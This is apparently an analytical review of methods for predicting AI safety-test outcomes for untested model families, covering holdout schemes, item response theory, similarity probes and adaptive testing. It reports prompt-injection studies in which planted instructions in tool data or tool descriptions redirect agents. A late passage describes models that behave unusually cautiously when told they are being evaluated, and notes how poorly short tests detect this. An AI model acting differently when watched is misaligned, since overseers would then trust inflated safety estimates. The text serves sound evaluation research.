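DeepSeek's four configurations are almost equally safe, so a predictor loses little by failing to distinguish them. Grok's vary widely, mainly because its non-reasoning models are much less safe. In English, Grok's eight non-reasoning configurations gave unsafe responses to 35.4 percent of prompts, compared with 22.0 percent for all 16 Grok configurations. A predictor that used only whether the model was a reasoning model would have an AUC of about 0.70 on Grok's English responses. This information is available without testing Grok, because xAI states in the models' names whether they use a reasoning step. But to learn how much this distinction affects safety, the predictor would need data from other families that have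 both kinds of model, and the safety difference between the two kinds would have to be similar in those families.

With Grok held out, the prompt-by-language rate could have a high AUC and still underestimate how often jailbreaks succeed on Grok's worst configuration. No configuration from another developer has a jailbreak success rate above 11.8 percent, so the predicted overall rate for Grok would be below that, while its worst configuration reached 28.1 percent.

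The last column of the table shows an error that neither predictor can avoid, because one default δ per language can't be right for both Grok and GPT. All 16 Grok configurations are least safe in English. When Grok is hidden, only 6 of the 45 visible configurations share this pattern, so the visible data suggest the opposite one. When GPT is hidden, 22 of the 49 visible configurations are least safe in English, but no GPT configuration is.

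Zhang and colleagues report higher variance under LOFO than under the other schemes. The average of 0.834 gives each fold equal weight, so the DeepSeek fold, which tests one base model, counts as much as the Gemini fold, which tests six. Results can differ greatly between families even when the predictor has some information about the new models. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) covers the related problem of using a model's scores on five benchmarks to predict its scores on the rest. On most of its tables of scores, predictions were worse for a hidden family than in ordinary cross-validation. On MTEB, a collection of tests for models that turn text into numerical vectors, the same method explained 87 percent of the variance for one hidden developer, Minishlab, and 32 percent for another, Jina AI.

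### Choosing the worse of two test conditions

Prompt difficulty is largely shared across developers' models. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how agents respond to instructions planted by an outsider, which varies much more from model to model. They tested 13 models from six developers as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks for a user. The tasks came in four suites: banking, Slack messaging, travel and office work. In each suite, they measured how often a planted instruction led the agent to do something the user had not asked for, first with the instruction in the data that a tool returned and then with the same instruction in the tool's description.

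Which condition was worse depended on the model. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 8.8 percent of the time in the data condition and 74.6 percent in the description condition. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 54.9 and 6.8 percent. An evaluator who can test only one condition per model needs to pick the worse one, because testing the milder condition makes the model look safer than it is. A higher attack success rate is therefore better here, because it means the evaluator has found more of the model's weakness.

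| How the evaluator chooses the condition | Attack success found |
|---|---|
| From other developers' models only (LOFO) | 30.5% |
| Always the description condition | 31.5% |
| Always the data condition | 37.5% |
| From other results in the same family | 41.7% |
| From the same model's results in the other three suites | 44.0% |
| With both results for the suite already known | 46.5% |

A model's own results in other suites correctly predict the worse condition in 77 percent of cases, and using them recovers most of the possible gain over always choosing the data condition. Using results from other developers' models is worse than using no evidence. Sakib and colleagues conclude that a model's family isn't a reliable basis for choosing the condition.

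In their full results, which cover all 52 combinations of model and suite, the 30.5 percent figure depends on a single close decision. Choosing the condition with the higher average among the visible families reproduces the figure. This rule picks the data condition for five of the six hidden families, so it matches the fixed choice there. When OpenAI is hidden, the other eight models average 38.6 percent in the description condition and 37.0 percent in the data condition, so the rule picks the description condition instead. That choice is better for GPT-5.4 but worse on average for each of OpenAI's other four models. It lowers the attack success found for the family from 38.2 to 20.1 percent, which accounts for the whole loss relative to the fixed choice.

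That decision depends on Gemini 3 Flash. The remaining seven models average 41.1 percent in the data condition and 33.4 percent in the description condition, so without Gemini 3 Flash the rule would have kept the data condition and LOFO would have tied with the fixed choice at 37.5 percent. The result is good evidence that one family's preference doesn't reliably carry over to another, but weak evidence that using other families is harmful.

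The 41.7 percent figure also needs care, because "other results in the same family" include the same model's results in other suites. Gemini 3 Flash is the only Google model in the study, so its family record contains only its own results. Choosing the right condition for this one model raises the overall average by 5.1 points, more than the entire gain of 4.2 points. Wrong choices for two Mistral models lower the average by 0.9 points.

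To remove this overlap, one can choose each model's condition from its siblings alone and use the data condition for the three models without siblings. On the published results, this rule gives 36.9 percent, slightly less than the fixed choice. A gap that small means little with 13 models, but these data show no sign that knowing a model's siblings helps, whereas knowing the model itself adds 6.6 points.

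LOFO does reasonably well on the safety table because a prompt's riskiness in a given language is similar across developers. In the agent study, the condition by itself explains almost none of the variation in outcomes. The outcomes depend on how a particular model responds to the condition, and holding out the model's family removes all the evidence about that response. Grok's unusual weakness in English is a similar case. A good LOFO score on a table of prompts therefore doesn't show that one can predict an unseen developer's peculiar weaknesses, which may be what a safety team most wants to find.

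### What counts as a family

Both studies group models by developer. This is easy to apply and fits the common practical question of what to expect from a company whose models nobody has tested. However, it also groups quite different models together. Grok's reasoning and non-reasoning models count as one family, as do GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1, even though each of those two does worse in the condition where the other does better.

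Models from the same developer may share weaknesses, but the extent may vary by developer. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark of grammar and translation, used a panel of models from five developers to help select its questions. This could have lowered the scores of those developers' other models if models from the same developer share blind spots. To check, *M-GATE* repeated the selection without each developer's panel model and rescored that developer's other models. On a scale where 1 is a perfect score, grammar scores rose by 0.12 for Meta's models and by 0.07 for DeepSeek's and xAI's. The changes for Google's models (+0.02) and OpenAI's (−0.01) were no larger than the noise. Including another Meta model in the fitting data would therefore probably improve predictions for a Meta model, while including another OpenAI model might not improve predictions for an OpenAI model.

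Grouping by developer can also put closely related models in different groups, because many teams build their models by further training another developer's weights. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) distinguishes three degrees of relatedness. Models of independent origin share no starting weights, data or training process. Models in the same series share some of these. Models with a shared base start from the same pretrained weights and diverge only in later training. The more closely two models are related, the more similar certain statistical features of their weights are. Checking this requires access to the weights, and all 61 configurations in the safety table run on closed models.

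Grouping models by shared weights doesn't always produce separate families either. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025), on predicting performance from a model's ancestry, includes an experiment with 143 models from the Qwen-2.5-7B family. Some were made by training a single parent model further on new data, and others by merging several parents, which means averaging their weights. If a merged model had one parent from Qwen and another from Llama, it would belong to both families, and a strict analyst would have to hold it out whenever they held out either family. Some models also have incomplete ancestry records.

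Analysts often assign models to families by name. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) holds out one family at a time from a public leaderboard, using the leaderboard's own family labels. The held-out families contain between 19 and 59 models. If a company had trained a Qwen model further and listed it under a new family name, holding out the Qwen family would leave that model in the fitting data.

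Models can be related in a third way, without sharing weights. In distillation, developers train one model on another's outputs, and the two models may come from different companies and have different architectures. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, note that such relationships are often undocumented. They derived a compact numerical description of the behaviour of each of 305 language models and found undocumented relationships by comparing these descriptions.

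### How hidden relatives make LOFO too easy

The toy table of two developers and three prompts illustrates the possible effect of an unrecognised relative. When family A is hidden, the prompt-by-language rate predicts A's 18 responses from those of B1 and B2. It correctly ranks 36 of the 56 safe-unsafe response pairs, counting ties as half, for an AUC of 0.64.

Now suppose a third developer, C, trains two models on A's outputs until they respond exactly as A1 and A2 do. Unaware of this, the analyst hides family A and fits the rate on B and C. The rate now ranks 47 of the 56 pairs correctly, and its AUC rises to 0.84. The fitting data contains no responses from family A, but half of it duplicates the held-out responses.

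The 0.84 figure is a fair estimate for a new developer that also trains its models on A's outputs. If the developer collected its own data and designed its own safety training, 0.64 is a better guide.

Real relatives are less alike than that, and a predictor that pools many models dilutes the effect of each. If one visible family with four configurations were a close relative of hidden Grok, it would make up 4 of the 45 configurations in each average. Kinship is a bigger problem if most developers learn from the same few models or buy similar training data, because every hidden family then has several partial relatives among the visible ones.

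There is some evidence that models from the same developer resemble one another. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (Qiao, Ding and Fan, 2026) measured how similarly 32 models from six families answered 10,000 benchmark questions. For 21 of the models, the most similar other model was in the same family, compared with about 5 expected by chance. The other 11 were most similar to a model from another company. Newer models were also closer, on average, to models from other families. Part of that trend may come from GPT-2, which is by far the oldest model in the set and the most unlike the others.

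Similarity between models can help predict failures if similar models fail on the same questions. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, cite two 2025 studies in which models from different providers chose the same wrong answers more often than their error rates alone would predict. They argue that the number of providers or families is a poor measure of how independently models fail. For 38 models, they measured how well two models' answers to the same open-ended prompts compress together, which indicates how much structure the texts share. Pairs whose answers shared less structure also tended to share fewer wrong answers on ten unrelated groups of benchmarks, even after controlling for similarity of meaning and for capability. The correlation was modest, averaging −0.22, but it was negative for all ten groups.

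But common ancestry doesn't affect every property. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) tests whether small models represent truth in similar ways because they were distilled from larger ones. Two models trained without a teacher fitted the common pattern better than several of the distilled models did. That paper studied internal representations of truth rather than refusals, and the answers that Qiao and colleagues and Tieman and Markou compared weren't refusals either. For a table like that of Zhang and colleagues, it is still an open question how much safety behaviour passes from one developer's models to another's through training on outputs.

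GPT-5.2 graded all five families in that table, so a predictor can learn the judge's consistent errors from four of them and get credit for predicting those errors in the fifth. The LOFO score is then accurate for a new family that GPT-5.2 will also grade, but somewhat too high for one that human reviewers will grade.

An analyst who suspects hidden links between families can rerun LOFO, holding out each family together with the models from other families most similar to it, and compare the score with that of plain LOFO. Similarity measures like Tieman and Markou's need only the models' outputs, so they work for closed models, and the analyst can compute them from ordinary prompts unrelated to safety. Part of any drop in the score will come from having less data to fit on, so a fair comparison also needs a run that holds out each family with an equal number of randomly chosen models from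 other families. If the score falls further when the similar models are held out than when the random ones are, the original LOFO score depended partly on related models in the training data.

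## Predicting from a few responses by the new model

The predictor is trained on no responses from the new model under LOFO, and on most of them under a random split. A team that has just gained access to a new developer's model is usually between these two cases, because it can run five or ten prompts in a few minutes before deciding whether to pay for a full evaluation. Even a few responses let an analyst start to replace the default ability that must be assumed when a whole family is missing.

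### Updating the ability estimate

Spagliardi and colleagues use a simple updating procedure in their work on English safety benchmarks. They estimate each prompt's difficulty β and discrimination α from models already tested, then keep these values fixed. For a new model they start from a prior, a bell-shaped distribution of plausible abilities with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After each response, the new estimate is the most probable ability given the prior and all the responses so far. It is the value of θ that solves

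−θ + Σ α_i (x_i − P_i) = 0, with P_i = σ(α_i(θ − β_i)).

Here x_i is 1 if the response to prompt i was safe and 0 if it was unsafe, and P_i is the probability of a safe response at ability θ. The term −θ pulls the estimate towards the prior mean of 0. Each response moves the estimate up or down, and moves it further if the response was unexpected or the prompt is highly discriminating.

Suppose the new model responds unsafely to a prompt with α = 1 and β = 0. The equation becomes −θ − σ(θ) = 0, which gives θ = −0.40, because σ(−0.40) is 0.40. The standard error, which measures the remaining uncertainty, falls from 1 to 0.90. A second unsafe response to a similar prompt lowers the estimate to −0.67 and the standard error to 0.83.

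The table shows how much the first response matters for different prompts, always starting from an ability of 0.

| First response | Discrimination α | Difficulty β | New ability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1 | 0 | −0.40 | 0.90 |
| Unsafe | 2 | 0 | −0.52 | 0.75 |
| Unsafe | 2 | −1 | −1.00 | 0.71 |
| Safe | 2 | −1 | 0.17 | 0.87 |

The last two rows use the same easy prompt. Failing it lowers the estimate by one point, but passing it raises the estimate by only 0.17, because most models pass.

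A single response can correct a bad default. In the earlier example of hiding Grok, the default ability of 0.92 ranked prompts A and B in the wrong order for Grok's non-reasoning models, while any ability below 0.25 would have ranked them correctly. If the prior has a mean of 0.92 and a standard deviation of 1, one unsafe response to prompt A lowers the estimate to −0.18, which is low enough to correct the ranking. A model with an ability of −0.36, the average for those Grok models, would give that unsafe response 75 percent of the time. Otherwise, its safe response would make the estimate slightly worse, raising it to about 1.05.

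More responses reduce the role of luck. The standard error is

SE = 1 / √(1 + Σ α_i² P_i(1 − P_i)),

so a prompt helps most when its outcome is uncertain. The average discrimination in Zhang and colleagues' table is 2.72. Ten prompts of that kind, each with an even chance of a safe response, would reduce the standard error to 0.23. If the model had a 95 percent chance of responding safely to each, ten prompts would reduce it only to 0.47. Most prompts in the table are closer to the second case, since models usually refuse.

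This procedure updates only the general ability θ. Each language's adjustment δ keeps its default value unless the evaluator also tests in that language. Ten English prompts would make Grok's non-reasoning models, which are least safe in English, look less safe in Bengali than they are. An evaluator who cares about several languages should spread even a few prompts among them.

### Placing a model by the similarity of its answers

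An IRT update uses only whether each response was safe. The wording of a response also shows, for example, whether the model refuses curtly, explains itself at length or offers an alternative. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) uses this wording to find already tested models that behave like the new one.

They collected answers from 82 models by 24 providers to 2,622 prompts, each taken from the last turn of a longer jailbreak conversation. To place a new model, they send it a few of these prompts, called probes. An embedding model turns each answer into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar numbers. The distance between two models over m probes is

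D = √((1/m) Σ_j ‖v_j − w_j‖²),

where v_j and w_j are the number lists for the two models' answers to probe j. A standard technique, multidimensional scaling, then gives each model a position in eight dimensions that preserves these distances as well as possible. Finally, a regression fitted to the already tested models predicts the jailbreak success rate from the position.

As an invented example, suppose there are two probes and the embedding gives one number per answer. The values are 0.9 and 0.2 for the new model, 0.8 and 0.3 for model X, and 0.1 and 0.7 for model Y. The new model's distance is 0.10 from X and 0.67 from Y. If jailbreaks succeed 20 percent of the time on X and 60 percent on Y, a predictor that uses the nearest model's rate would predict 20 percent for the new model, without anyone having to judge whether its two answers were safe.

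Helm, Liu and Yang tested the method on the 79 models with complete data. They drew 200 random splits into 50 training models and 29 test models, and gave the predictor between 1 and 100 randomly chosen probes from each test model. The target was the test model's jailbreak success rate over all 2,622 prompts. (These include 254 harmless prompts, so a model that answers harmless questions gets a somewhat higher rate.)

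With five probes, every method predicted better than the population mean, the average rate of the training models. A weighted average of the similarity prediction and the unsafe share among the probes also beat the same-provider mean, the average rate of training models from the same company. The best method added a one-parameter IRT model to this mixture. Its mean error at five probes was 10.8 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for the IRT model alone. Similarity alone beat IRT with very few probes, but IRT was more accurate from ten probes onwards.

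Helm, Liu and Yang also tried to identify the most susceptible quarter of models. They scored the predictions by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is 1 for a predictor that ranks all of these models first and about 0.25 for random ranking. The mixture of similarity and the probes' unsafe share reached an AUPRC of 0.84 with 10 probes and 0.94 with 50.

However, the similarity method contributes little to the 0.94. With 50 probes, the share of unsafe responses is a good estimate of the overall rate, and it received 84 percent of the weight in the mixture on average. Adding similarity reduced the mean error by 0.052 at 5 probes but by 0.003 at 50. The other models' records therefore help mainly with about ten probes or fewer.

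That is also where the random split over models matters most. Of the 82 models, 70 share a provider with at least one other, and OpenAI has 12. When an OpenAI model is in the test set, some other OpenAI models are almost certainly in the training set. Even when a provider has only two models in the experiment and one is in the test set, the other has a 64 percent chance of being in the training set. Some closely related models also have different providers. The collection includes a Nemotron model that NVIDIA built from Llama 3.3 and a DeepSeek model with Llama weights.

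The experiment shows that a few probes help predict outcomes for a new model when most developers are already familiar. It doesn't show how large the error would be for a model from a new developer, because neither the main experiments nor the appendices hold out all of a developer's models. Doing so would probably change the error little at 50 probes, where the prediction rests mainly on the new model's own responses, but could change it a lot at five. Twelve models were the only ones from their developer, so reporting their errors separately would give a first indication.

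Sharing a provider did not always predict behaviour well, though. The same study tested a defence against jailbreaks that places an example of a refused request before the user's prompt. For each target model, the example was one that had worked well on another model. Taking it from the model with the most similar answers reduced the jailbreak success rate by 32.7 points on average, compared with 28.6 for a model from the same provider. Using a same-provider model worked no better than using a randomly chosen one. These figures come from a judge that looks for refusal phrases. When GPT-4o-mini judged the responses instead, the advantage of similarity shrank to 0.9 points.

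The choice of judge also affects how to interpret the prediction errors. The average jailbreak success rate was 51.3 percent with the phrase-matching judge and 22.6 percent with GPT-4o-mini. For a single model, the two judges' rates differed by 28.8 points on average, more than twice the best method's error at five probes. The two judges' safety rankings of the models were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.87. Five probes may thus be enough to rank models roughly, but a predicted rate is hard to interpret without knowing which judge was used.

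### Similarity when the whole family is hidden

The similarity method has passed a LOFO test on capability benchmarks. In *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026) used up to 95 models from 20 families to predict scores on tests of law, medicine, translation and maths. They hid one family, gave the predictor a few answers from each model in it, and used only models from other families as references. They repeated this with 1,024 random sets of questions.

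The table shows the mean error on two of the four tests, where scores run from 0 to 1.

| Method | LegalBench, 1 question | 4 | 16 | 64 | MATH, 1 question | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the other families | 0.093 | 0.093 | 0.093 | 0.093 | 0.234 | 0.234 | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| Score on the questions tried | 0.462 | 0.196 | 0.096 | 0.048 | 0.353 | 0.167 | 0.079 | 0.039 |
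| One-parameter IRT | 0.399 | 0.171 | 0.080 | 0.039 | 0.311 | 0.139 | 0.065 | 0.031 |
| Similarity | 0.090 | 0.068 | 0.051 | 0.034 | 0.147 | 0.105 | 0.082 | 0.070 |

With one response from the new model, IRT is much worse than ignoring that model and predicting the average of the others, because this version of IRT estimates ability by maximum likelihood, without a prior. The best-fitting ability is minus infinity after one wrong answer and plus infinity after one right answer. On LegalBench, IRT is still worse than the average with four questions. A prior like the one Spagliardi and colleagues use would prevent such extreme estimates, so these results don't show that IRT with a sensible prior would do badly.

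A single answer helped the similarity method a lot on MATH but hardly at all on LegalBench. This is probably because the method compares whole written solutions on MATH, and even one can reveal a lot about the model, while on multiple-choice tests such as LegalBench it records only which option the model chose. Translations are also free text, and a single one reduced the error from 0.049 to 0.039. Refusals are free text too, so the method could plausibly work as well for predicting a new model family's safety, but this experiment didn't test that.

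Zhang and colleagues' safety table may have too few reference models, since it has only 12 base models when Grok is hidden. When Helm, Johnson and Priebe used 20 reference models, the error depended heavily on which ones they happened to draw. On MATH, the middle half of the errors ran from 0.078 to 0.201, and the largest was 0.427.

A new model's unsafe rate can also fall outside the range of the reference models' rates. A predictor that copies the nearest known models can't predict a rate above the highest of theirs. It would have underestimated the rate for Grok's least safe configuration, which is far less safe than any other developer's. Using more probes to find the nearest model wouldn't have fixed this. The share of unsafe responses to those probes isn't limited by the reference models' rates, which is a good reason to include it in the prediction.

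### Choosing the next prompt

Random probes waste many queries on prompts that a model is almost certain to refuse. Adaptive testing picks each prompt in light of the earlier responses. The usual criterion is Fisher information,

I = α² P(1 − P),

which is what each prompt adds under the square root in the standard error. Suppose the current estimate is −0.40 and two prompts both have α = 2. A prompt with β = −0.40 has an even chance of a safe response and an information value of 1. A prompt with β = −3 will almost certainly get a safe response, and its information value is 0.02. The evaluator would run the first prompt, update the ability and choose again.

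*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a few of a model's responses can predict its full benchmark score, using eight safety benchmarks and up to 192 models. Each of 20 random splits used 75 percent of the models to estimate the prompts' properties and the other 25 percent to test the shortened benchmarks. On three benchmarks, about ten adaptively chosen prompts estimated a model's full score with 18 to 34 percent less error than ten random prompts. Two of these benchmarks measure refusal of harmful requests, and the third measures whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful. The ten adaptively chosen prompts also ranked the test models in nearly the same order as the full benchmarks did, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.94.

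The benefit shrank as the number of prompts grew. With 25 chosen prompts, the error was 4 to 21 percent lower than with 25 random ones. With 50, random prompts did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. This fits the jailbreak study, where information from other models was most useful when the new model had answered very few prompts.

Spagliardi and colleagues found that some benchmarks could be shortened substantially and others not at all. They held out 10 models in each of 70 to 100 random splits and checked whether a short test ranked those models in the same order as the full benchmark.

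| Benchmark | Prompts in the short test | Rank correlation, adaptive | Rank correlation, random prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 6 of 5,694 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic red-teaming | 51 of 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 20 of 100 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| HarmBench | 17 of 400 | 0.90 | 0.92 |

The second row is the most relevant to the multilingual table, because most of its prompts come from the same red-teaming data. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, random selection needed about 556 questions to reach a correlation of 0.90, fewer than any other method. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that adaptive prompts helped on HarmBench, but they measured the error in the score. That may explain the apparent conflict with the HarmBench row, since a method can estimate scores more accurately without ranking ten models more accurately.

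Both studies hold out whole models, so they avoid a problem with random splits of single responses, which can be too easy when one model's repeated responses, or its responses at different temperatures, land in both the fitting data and the test set. But both studies leave related models in the fitting data. Alibaba supplied 36 of the 192 models in the larger study. The model list also includes GPT-4o mini both with and without a date in its name, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found two catalogue entries that appear to lead to the same weights. A random split can put one entry of such a pair in the fitting data and the other in the test set.

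The siblings influence an adaptive test indirectly, through its estimates of which prompts are difficult and which are informative. If a quarter of the fitting data came from Qwen models, the test would favour prompts that separate Qwen models from one another and from the rest. These might not be the best prompts for testing a model from a developer with different safety training. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that the estimates are specific to the models used to fit them. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues likewise say that a shortened test doesn't show that its prompts will stay informative for future models. The two studies therefore support adaptive testing for another model from a similar population, but don't establish its accuracy for a new family.

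Discrimination estimates can be unreliable even without a new family. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into random halves, picked the 25 most discriminating HarmBench prompts in one half, and estimated those prompts' discrimination again in the other. The second estimate was only 38 percent of the first. Adding a prior against extreme values raised this to 76 percent. An adaptive test selects the prompts with the highest estimated discrimination, so it is especially exposed to overestimates. A prompt with an inflated α moves the ability estimate too far and makes the standard error too small.

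A single ability may also not be enough to describe a model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found three main dimensions across the eight benchmarks, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, so ten prompts about harmful requests would be very weak evidence of whether a new model tells the truth. This is less of a problem for the multilingual table, where a single dimension fits the prompts fairly well.

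A short test is also vulnerable to a model that behaves unusually well when tested. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues simulated this by telling models in the system prompt that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. When the models followed this instruction on every prompt, their estimated ability rose by a median of 1.69. Comparing the new estimate with the model's earlier one detected 84 percent of these cases, but a new developer's model has no earlier estimate. Another check, which needs no earlier estimate, looks for implausible patterns, such as a model failing easy prompts but passing hard ones. It detected only 35 percent of these cases.

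### A test for the missing case

Results on other benchmarks suggest that a new family may change which method an evaluator should prefer. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* compares ways to predict a full capability score from a subset of questions. When the researchers held out whole families, the leading methods performed more similarly, though the same one was generally still best. When they fitted on weaker models and tested on the strongest 30 percent, a different method did best.

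That method starts from the new model's own score on the questions it has answered. It uses the other models only to correct for those questions being easier or harder than the rest. Suppose a new model gives unsafe responses to 4 of 10 randomly chosen prompts out of 315. A predictor based on other models expects an unsafe rate of 0.38 on those ten and 0.28 on the remaining 305, so the ten were unusually risky. The corrected estimate is

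0.40 + (305/315) × (0.28 − 0.38) = 0.30.

If the predictor's expectations are too low by the same amount on all prompts, the error cancels in the subtraction. This makes the method attractive for an unfamiliar developer, whose general level of safety can't be inferred from the other models. With only ten responses the estimate is still noisy, and because it is a single overall rate, it can't be used to identify which prompts are dangerous.

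Zhang and colleagues' table contains the responses needed to test how well safety can be predicted from a few responses by a model in a new family. An analyst would hide all 16 Grok configurations, reveal ten responses from one of them, update its ability estimate and predict its other 3,140 cells. The remaining Grok configurations would stay hidden, including the same model at other temperatures. The analyst would repeat this with different sets of ten prompts, for every configuration in every family, and then with 5, 20 and 50 responses. A second run could hide only the target model and leave the other models in its family visible. Comparing the two runs would show how much those other models improve prediction at each number of responses.

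The AUC might improve less than expected, because a better ability estimate for a single configuration mainly changes the level of its predictions. The improvement should be larger when the analyst ranks responses from all 16 Grok configurations together, since ten responses from each would begin to separate the reasoning models from the non-reasoning ones. It is unclear whether this would be enough for the IRT model to outperform the prompt-by-language rate, which did better when the family was completely hidden. A fair comparison would also adjust the rate using the same ten responses, for instance by raising or lowering all its predictions for a configuration to match them.

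## How baselines, measures and the number of groups change the verdict

Evaluators judge a predictor against a simpler baseline. The comparison is fair only if both use the same information, so choosing the baseline on the test data makes it unfair. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) measured how much this matters for safety routers, which pick one model from a pool to answer each request. A router is worth having only if it leads to less harm than sending every request to the safest single model. The evaluator can identify that model from the training data, as a company would have to, or from the test data.

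In an invented example, a pool has two models and the test has two equally large categories of harm. Model X gives harmful answers to 10 percent of weapons requests and 30 percent of fraud requests, and model Y has the opposite rates. An evaluator who hides the weapons requests and chooses a model using the fraud requests will pick Y, which gives harmful answers to 30 percent of the weapons requests. An evaluator who chooses using the weapons requests will pick X and report 10 percent. Hiding the fraud requests gives the same two figures. Choosing on the test data therefore cuts the baseline's harm rate from 30 to 10 percent, although nobody could have made those choices before seeing the test data.

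Under a random split, every fold contains both categories, so each model has a harm rate of about 20 percent in both the training and test data. Choosing on the test data therefore gains only a little from chance differences between folds.

Bhatti and Vaddina found this pattern in the answers of 44 models to 393 harmful requests from the HELM Safety benchmark. Under random splits, choosing the baseline on the test data lowered its harm rate by 0.003 for pools of two models and by 0.030 for the full pool. When they held out whole harm categories, it lowered the rate by 0.045 and 0.113, respectively. The last of these reductions reversed the verdict on the router.

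| What answers the hidden requests | Harm rate |
|---|---|
| Safest model, chosen on the hidden requests | 0.000 |
| Router | 0.082 |
| Safest model, chosen on the training requests | 0.113 |

In each fold, at least one of the 44 models gave no harmful answers, so no router could have beaten the baseline in the first row. The router beats the baseline in the last row by 0.031. That margin is weak evidence about routing, because the tuned router sent all the requests in a fold to one model and won only by picking a better model than the baseline in some folds.

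The size of the effect is uncertain. The 0.113 figure depends on counting an answer as harmful if either of two AI judges did, and it falls to 0.012 with the GPT judge alone. For pools of two models, hiding categories reduces performance by 0.041 more than a random split does, but by only 0.011 more without the copyright requests. Only three of seven safety datasets passed the statistical test that Bhatti and Vaddina had fixed in advance. Choosing the baseline on the test data can never make the baseline look worse, but the size of the apparent improvement varies greatly.

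Zhang and colleagues also identified their best baseline from its test scores, which probably did no harm. Under LOFO the prompt-by-language rate beat the next-best baseline by more than 0.3, so an analyst who compared the baselines on the visible families would almost certainly have picked the same one. Choosing between the rate and IRT in advance is harder, because someone who relied on the random split would pick IRT and lose 0.029 of AUC on a new family. In the LOLO comparison, the baseline may instead be too weak, because the comparison doesn't include a rate for each prompt across the visible languages.

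### The right order with the wrong rates

AUC depends only on how a predictor ranks cases, so it can be high even when the predicted rate of unsafe responses is badly wrong, especially if the held-out family is much less safe than the families used for fitting. In the invented example below, a predictor fitted to safer families estimates how often a new model will respond unsafely to 1,000 prompts.

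| Kind of prompt | Prompts | Predicted unsafe | Actually unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to refuse | 800 | 1% (8) | 5% (40) |
| Intermediate | 150 | 10% (15) | 50% (75) |
| Hard to refuse | 50 | 50% (25) | 90% (45) |
| All | 1,000 | 4.8% (48) | 16% (160) |

Pairing each of the 840 safe responses with each of the 160 unsafe ones gives 134,400 pairs. The predictor ranks 94,575 of these correctly and ties on 36,250, so its AUC is 0.84, about the same as that of the full IRT model under LOFO. But a company that relied on the predicted rate would expect one unsafe response in 21 and get one in 6. A predictor with exactly the right rates (5, 50 and 90 percent) would also have an AUC of 0.84, because it would put the prompts in the same order.

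The Brier score does separate the two predictors. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. For prompts with a true unsafe rate p and a predicted rate q, its expected value is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term is the unavoidable error from not knowing how each response will turn out. The second is the error added by predicting the wrong rate. The correct predictor has a Brier score of 0.080 and the other has 0.113, where lower is better. A simpler check is to print the predicted and observed unsafe rates side by side, which here are 4.8 and 16 percent.

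Errors of this kind are bound to occur in the Stanford data because the average of the other developers' rates underestimates Grok's rate and overestimates DeepSeek's.

Zhang and colleagues plot the calibration of several predictors under the random split only. They also report a typical error of 0.136 between the IRT model's predicted probabilities and the observed rates, but they don't describe holding out a family or language when measuring it. The study therefore shows that IRT can rank responses from a new family or in a new language, but not that it can estimate how many will be unsafe. They could test this with the predictions already used to compute the LOFO and LOLO scores.

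### One AUC for all folds, or an average

Once every fold has its predictions, the analyst can calculate an AUC in each fold and average them, or pool all the hidden responses and calculate a single AUC. The two results can differ, as they do in the toy table of two developers, where 14 of family A's 18 responses were safe and 10 of family B's were.

Under LOFO, the global rate gives every response in the hidden family the other family's safe rate, so A's responses all score 0.56 and B's all score 0.78. All scores within a fold are tied, so the AUC is 0.5 in each fold and on average. In the pooled list, however, the less safe family has the higher scores. Of the 288 pairs of a safe and an unsafe response, 40 are in the right order, 112 are in the wrong order and 136 are tied. The pooled AUC is therefore 0.375, worse than chance.

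Pooling can also raise the score. If the analyst had some evidence about each family and predicted 0.78 for every case in A and 0.56 for every case in B, the average of the two within-family AUCs would still be 0.5, but the pooled AUC would be 0.625.

The average AUC measures how well a predictor ranks the responses of one new family at a time. The pooled AUC also depends on whether the predictor ranks the families in the right order, so it suits a team that wants to compare several new developers. In the Stanford study, the two differ by at most 0.002 under the random split, whose folds all contain the same mix of models and languages. The IRT model's LOFO score is an average, and pooling would probably lower it, because the model assigns a new family a default ability and so can't predict that Grok is less safe than DeepSeek. Bhatti and Vaddina avoid the ambiguity by always averaging within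 folds.

### Millions of responses from five families

If 1.9 million responses were independent and 10 percent were unsafe, the margin of error on that rate would be 0.04 percentage points. But responses from the same family resemble one another, and a LOFO score is supposed to describe families that nobody has tested yet. Suppose the table has G families with n responses each. The variance of the average score is then roughly

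s_b² / G + s_w² / (G n),

where s_b is the spread of true scores between families and s_w is the noise in single responses. More responses shrink only the second term. If true AUCs vary between families with a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error for five families is at least 0.022, however many prompts the team runs. With twenty families, the minimum would be 0.011. A team that wants to know how a predictor will do on new developers should therefore spend its money on more developers rather than on more repeats.

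When two predictors are tested on the same families, the uncertainty in their comparison depends on how much the difference between them varies across families. Under LOFO, the prompt-by-language rate outperforms the full IRT model by 0.029 on average. As an invented example with the same average, suppose the differences in the five families were 0.070, 0.050, 0.040, 0.010 and −0.025. A standard 95 percent interval for the average would run from −0.017 to 0.075. Such results would favour the rate but would not rule out that IRT is better for the typical new family.

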